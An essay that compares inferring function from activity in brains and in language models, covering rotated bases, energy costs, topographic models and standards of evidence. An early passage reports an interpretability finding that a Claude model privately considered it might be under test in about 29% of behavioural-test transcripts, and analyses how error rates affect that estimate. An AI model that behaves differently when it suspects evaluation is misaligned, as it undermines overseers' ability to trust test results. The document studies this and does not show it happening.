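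Base rates also limit what an active feature shows about the model. Suppose a feature is active in 60% of transcripts where the model treats a scenario as a test and in 3% of the others, so its activation multiplies the odds by 20. If the model treats 80% of a set of artificial scenarios as tests, an active feature raises that probability to about 99%. If it treats one ordinary conversation in 1,000 as a test, the same activation raises the probability only to about 2%. The factor of 20 may also be different in ordinary conversations, because a feature for suspicious content will be active in many that are about spam, fraud or detective novels.

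Anthropic has continued to use such methods. In 2026, it tried sparse autoencoder features and other interpretability tools as practical aids in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic also analysed the internal activations of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be being tested.

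How often the model really treats those tests as tests depends on the errors of the method. If $p$ is the true share, $s$ the chance of detecting a real case and $f$ the chance of a false alarm, then

$$0.29 = s\,p + f(1-p)$$

Suppose the method detects 80% of real cases. The true share would then be 36% with no false alarms, 27% with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 7% with a rate of 25%. Researchers could estimate the false-alarm rate by applying the method to ordinary conversations, but only if they had another reason to think the model did not treat those as tests too.

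## Is the inference safer in models than in brains?

Anthropic's researchers could read every activation in the model exactly and change any of them, which nobody can do with a person in a scanner. This access removes many practical obstacles to finding out what a part does. But it doesn't make inferring function from activity much safer, because some of the reasons for trusting that inference in a brain don't apply to a model.

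### What models make easier

Researchers know a model's activations and every weight connecting its parts, so they can trace how information travels through it. Han and colleagues point out that tracing information from one brain network to another requires high resolution in both space and time, which is hard to get from human brain imaging.

Interventions are also cleaner in models. A researcher can run a model on a sentence, change one unit and run it on the same sentence again, so any difference in the output must come from the change. The unit can then be restored, which returns the model to exactly its original state, whereas a monkey is never in the same state on two trials. Models also allow far more tests. Han and colleagues tested the neurons for each task on every other task, a total of 2,070 combinations per model, while Katz and colleagues silenced LIP in 21 sessions.

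Researchers can also repeat a model's training, which they cannot do with a person's development. They can start from different random weights and check whether a part with the same role appears again. If it does, the role is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

Researchers still have to choose a baseline, and later layers may still compensate for an ablation. Exact activation values also help less if there is nothing special about the units they belong to.

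### A selective unit that disappears

Each unit in a layer is one axis of a space, and the layer's activations are a point in that space. Suppose a layer with two units represents a face as (1, 0) and a house as (0, 1). The next layer subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, so a positive result means a face and a negative one a house. Rotating both points clockwise by 45 degrees doesn't change the result if the next layer's weights are rotated to match.

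| | Face | House | Weight in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, original | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 2, original | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Result, original | 1 | −1 | |
| Unit 1, rotated | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Unit 2, rotated | −0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |
| Result, rotated | 1 | −1 | |

The result is the same for both pictures, but unit 1, which responded only to faces, now responds equally to faces and houses. Unit 2's activation still has a different sign for each. A localiser that compared the sizes of activations and ignored their signs, as the language localiser did, would find no difference in either unit.

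Ablation doesn't solve the problem. In the original version, setting unit 1 to zero spoils the answer for faces but not for houses, and setting unit 2 to zero does the reverse. In the rotated version, setting unit 1 to zero changes nothing, and setting unit 2 to zero spoils both answers. A researcher would find a double dissociation only in the original version, although both versions compute the same thing.

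*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) states the general point. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of two successive layers and $R$ is any rotation, then

$$W_2 R^{-1} R\, W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$$

This works only if nothing between the two layers treats the units separately. Many neurons output zero when their input is negative. If the rotated units did this, the face would change from (0.71, −0.71) to (0.71, 0), and its result would fall from 1 to 0, while the result for the house would stay at −1. So the choice of axes matters when a function is applied to each unit separately, because rotating them can change the result.

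Apart from some details of rescaling, a transformer's residual stream has no function that acts on each unit separately. Attention heads and feed-forward networks read from it and write to it through tables of weights, so a researcher can rotate the whole stream and adjust those weights to compensate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a model with 200 million parameters, after removing the rescaling that depends on the axes. The rotation made almost no difference to how well the model predicted text. If a researcher ran the language localiser on both versions, the top 1% of units would pick out different directions, even though the two models would write the same text.

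This threatens the language and grammar units, which are coordinates of a layer's output, more than Han's neurons, which come after a non-linear function.

### Training partly aligns the axes

A model might still have meaningful axes even if its architecture allows any axes. Elhage and colleagues tested for this using kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. If a model represented things along arbitrary directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random.

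They then trained a model whose layers computed in one set of axes while the residual stream carried the results in another. Extreme values appeared along the axes used for computing, but not in the stream. The researchers provisionally attribute this to Adam, a common training method that scales the update to each weight separately. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains how Adam differs from simple gradient descent with a thought experiment in which a network's weights are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. With simple gradient descent, the rotation doesn't change the final model, but with Adam it does.

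Extreme values show that some axes are unusual, but not that those axes correspond to anything in language. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested for that correspondence directly, using layer outputs from 12 language models and leaving out tokens with abnormally large activations. For each unit or voxel in another system, they found the model unit whose activity correlated best with it on some sentences, then measured the pair's correlation on different sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the model's axes.

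| Compared with | Original axes | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Human language regions, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Human language regions, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The original axes did better than random axes for every pair of models, and for every model in both brain experiments. They also matched features such as correct grammar and the emotional tone of words better in most or all of the models. But the best rotation the researchers found did much better than the original axes, especially for other models and for the linguistic features. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical".

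Most of this alignment comes from training. In five sizes of the Pythia model, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 before training, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 after training.

The result gives some support to localisers that use layer outputs, but I think it also shows a weakness. A random axis matches another model's units nearly as well as a real one does, with a correlation of 0.25 instead of 0.27. A unit's response to sentences is therefore weak evidence that the unit is special, because many arbitrary directions might respond about as well. One could test this directly by running the localiser on a rotated copy of the model, ablating the top 1% of the rotated axes, and checking whether that does as much harm as ablating the top 1% of the original units.

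A unit in one model may also have no close counterpart in a retrained copy, so a claim about that unit may not carry over. Two Pythia models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data had an average correlation of 0.30 between matched units.

The inference is safer for neurons that come after a non-linear function. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that changing the non-linear function moves the axes around which activations cluster. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. Circuits made of feed-forward neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the feed-forward layers' outputs. With a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons could reproduce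 the model's choice between verb forms almost perfectly.

A neuron can still have more than one meaning. De Varda and colleagues note that an axis can carry more information than a random direction and still respond to several unrelated things. The brain is not always simpler in this respect. Hu and colleagues describe recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which task information could still be decoded after researchers excluded the individually selective neurons.

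### Activity that costs energy

A brain's activity is expensive, which gives some reason to think it is useful. The argument goes like this.

1. Producing and transmitting signals uses a lot of energy.
2. Animals that spent much energy on useless activity would, other things being equal, leave fewer offspring.
3. So most of the brain's activity probably benefits the animal.
4. So an active region is probably contributing something.

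Signalling in the brain is known to use a lot of energy. *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System* estimates that a single nerve impulse uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, which cells use to carry energy. It attributes about 52% of the neocortex's energy use to signalling, while Raichle gives a range of 60–80% for the whole brain in *The restless brain*. Raichle considers this energy use one of the most persuasive arguments that the brain's endogenous activity matters. *Neuroscience of Behavior* argues that such high energy use would be unlikely to persist through evolution without a clear benefit.

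But brain activity may serve a purpose other than the task under study. *Cognition is entangled with metabolism* suggests that background activity helps to maintain the connections between neurons, and raises the possibility that it is otherwise just noise. Such activity would be worth the energy it uses even if it contributed nothing to the task.

The argument is also weakest for the activity that a contrast measures. A task adds little to the brain's energy use, so natural selection would have acted less strongly against an unnecessary brief response than against unnecessary constant activity. If a region receives another region's output through connections it needs for other purposes, the disadvantages of suppressing its response might outweigh the energy saved.

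Even this modest argument doesn't apply to a standard transformer. Multiplying a unit's value by a weight takes the same computation whether the value is 0 or 1,000, and Han and colleagues note that nothing in training penalises the number of active neurons. Some models save computation by running only part of the network on each token, but training still doesn't penalise high activations in that part. An unused activation can therefore persist as long as it doesn't make the predictions worse.

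Neuroscientists have suggested that brains specialise to save energy, since using a separate set of neurons for each kind of task leaves most of them quiet. Models specialise without any pressure to save energy, which Han and colleagues take to mean that energy can't be the only reason. They think the reason may be interference. If two computations share neurons, their signals can get mixed up, and learning that improves one may damage the other.

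### What "localised" means without anatomy

A brain region has a location that doesn't depend on the task used to study it. Its cells are next to each other, often respond to similar things, and share a blood supply. In a transformer layer, the order of the units is arbitrary, so swapping unit 12 with unit 3,000, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's output. Apart from indicating which layer the units are in, calling a function "localised" may therefore mean that it depends on few units, and for the language localiser the researchers chose that number.

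Some researchers have given models an artificial anatomy. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) built Topo-Omni in three steps from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that accepts text, pictures and sound.

1. After each layer, they added a learned table of weights that assigns the activations to positions on a flat sheet, and another that converts them back.
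2. They joined the sheets from all the layers into one.
3. They trained the model on 4,364 videos with captions written by the original model, and rewarded it when nearby units behaved alike.

For units $i$ and $j$, let $r_{ij}$ be the correlation between their activities and $d_{ij}$ a measure of closeness that falls with their distance on the sheet. Training minimised the usual loss plus 20 times a spatial loss:

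$$L_{\text{spatial}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \text{corr}(r_{ij}, d_{ij})\big)$$

This is 0 if similarity follows closeness perfectly and 0.5 if the two are unrelated.

Localisers from brain research then identified clusters of selective units on the sheet. In the part of the model that processes pictures, 339 units responded more to faces than to objects, and they also responded more to faces than to any other category tested. Across ten kinds of stimulus, their average response had a correlation of 0.88 with that of the human fusiform face area. A version trained without the spatial loss matched the human response profiles about as well, so the spatial loss affected where the selective units were more than what they responded to.

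To test whether the units mattered, the researchers calculated the average difference in activation between faces and the other categories. Adding this difference to 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every stimulus. Subtracting it from the top 10% reduced face identification almost to zero but had little effect on identification of bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the clusters for those other categories hardly affected face identification.

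AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the units are both necessary and sufficient for perceiving faces. The experiments show that later parts of the model use a face signal in these units, and the specific loss makes general damage an unlikely explanation. But the researchers copied the signal they added from the model's own responses to faces, so they would have got the same result from units that only pass on an earlier decision. Subtracting the difference also does more than switch the units off, because it can signal that there is no face. And it doesn't show that the model would still fail without the units once the rest of it had adjusted. Finches recover their song through this kind of adjustment.

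The clusters don't show that the original model had a face region either. Converting the activations to the sheet and back is designed to leave them almost unchanged, so the sheet is partly a new set of axes for the same information, as in the example with two units. The clusters are compact because training with the spatial loss made them so. That compactness makes Topo-Omni useful for imitating experiments in which researchers stimulate a patch of cortex.

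### Does training give parts a function?

If a part's function is the effect it was selected for, a model's parts may have functions because training selected them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that supporters of this approach usually allow that functions can arise by natural selection "or by some other similar process". It is debatable whether training is similar enough.

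One answer is yes, because training keeps or strengthens weights based on what they do to the model's predictions. A part that helps to predict text is therefore there partly because it helps. Justin Garson argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that selection doesn't require reproduction, and that an activity can be a part's function if it helped the part to persist while others in a population did not. Some philosophers apply a similar idea to the brain, where experience preserves some synapses and eliminates others. On this view, the region for written words would have a selected function in reading. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a function-based theory of meaning to the vectors that represent words in a model, and argues that they describe the contexts in which words appear.

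The other answer is that training adjusts parts without selecting among them. Garson's account needs a population whose members persist at different rates. Ordinary training has one set of weights and changes all of them slightly at each step, following a calculated gradient, rather than testing alternative neurons and discarding the worse ones. One reply is that the possible values of a weight compete, but training never tries most of those values.

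I find the negative answer more convincing for Garson's theory as he states it, though a broader theory could avoid requiring a population. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, defends Millikan's view that the products of learning can also derive functions from the mechanism that produced them. If that extends to machines, a neuron might get its function from a training method that engineers chose because it produces models that predict text. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, reject selected-effect theories altogether.

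A positive answer wouldn't make activity much better evidence of what a component does, because training also produces by-products, such as the extreme values that Elhage and colleagues studied. Models predicted text just as well when they were trained in a way that nearly eliminated these values, so the values seem to be a side effect of the training method, as the heart's noise is a side effect of pumping. If a component was useful in training, it was useful for predicting the training text, which may not be what a researcher is testing. For example, an attention head that is active during a story about false beliefs might be there because it helps to track repeated names.

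A selected function would be more useful than Cummins's account for explaining failure. If training selected Merullo's inhibition heads for suppressing wrong answers, they have that function and failed to perform it in the colours task. On Cummins's account, they contributed little to that task.

Researchers can study this history more easily in models than in animals, because developers can save copies of a model during training. They could ablate a head in each copy and see whether it became stronger as it became more useful for copying names. That would be evidence about why the head is there, whichever definition of "function" is right.

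### Proposed standards of evidence

Hu and colleagues organise their advice for studying mechanisms around five questions.

1. Is a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a pattern across many units the right thing to study?
2. Does the system use the information found there?
3. What role does the part play?
4. How do the roles of different parts depend on one another?
5. What stays the same in other conditions or in another trained copy?

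They add that every answer depends on how researchers measured it. One study need not answer all five questions, and answering the last may lead researchers to revisit the first. For example, if the algorithm stays much the same across tasks or model sizes while the heads that carry it out change, the circuit would be a better thing to study than any one head. They say that a mechanism found in a model is only a hypothesis about the world outside the model, or about the brain, until independent evidence supports it.

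Arora and colleagues use a more numerical standard from earlier work on circuits. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the right verb. Write $m_{\text{all}}$ for the intact model, $m_{\text{none}}$ for the model with every part replaced by its average, $m_C$ for the model with only the circuit intact, and $m_{-C}$ for the model with only the circuit replaced. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_C - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{-C} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

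A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 for completeness. If the four values are 4, 0, 3.6 and 2, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.5. The circuit can do nearly all of the task alone, but the rest of the model can do half of it, perhaps because the rest contains a backup.

The proposals disagree about how much evidence is enough to show what a component does. A circuit with perfect scores would meet Arora's standard even if nobody knew what any of its neurons computed. For Hu and colleagues, those scores would show that the model uses the circuit but leave open what role each neuron plays. The Topo-Omni researchers claim that a cluster is necessary and sufficient after driving and suppressing it, but Hu's group would also want predictions that distinguish units that detect faces from units that relay the result.

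Researchers also disagree about which parts of a model to study. Arora and colleagues favour neurons, because sparse autoencoders only approximate the model and leave part of it unexplained. De Varda and colleagues think single units and patterns across many units each reveal something the other misses. Hu and colleagues recommend testing the choice each time.

Hu's standard is the better guide to what a part does because it requires researchers to test rival accounts of the part against each other. It is also harder to apply, because it sets neither the number of rival accounts to test nor a minimum effect size. Faithfulness and completeness are at least numbers that two research groups can compare, provided they use the same replacement values and the same measure of the output.
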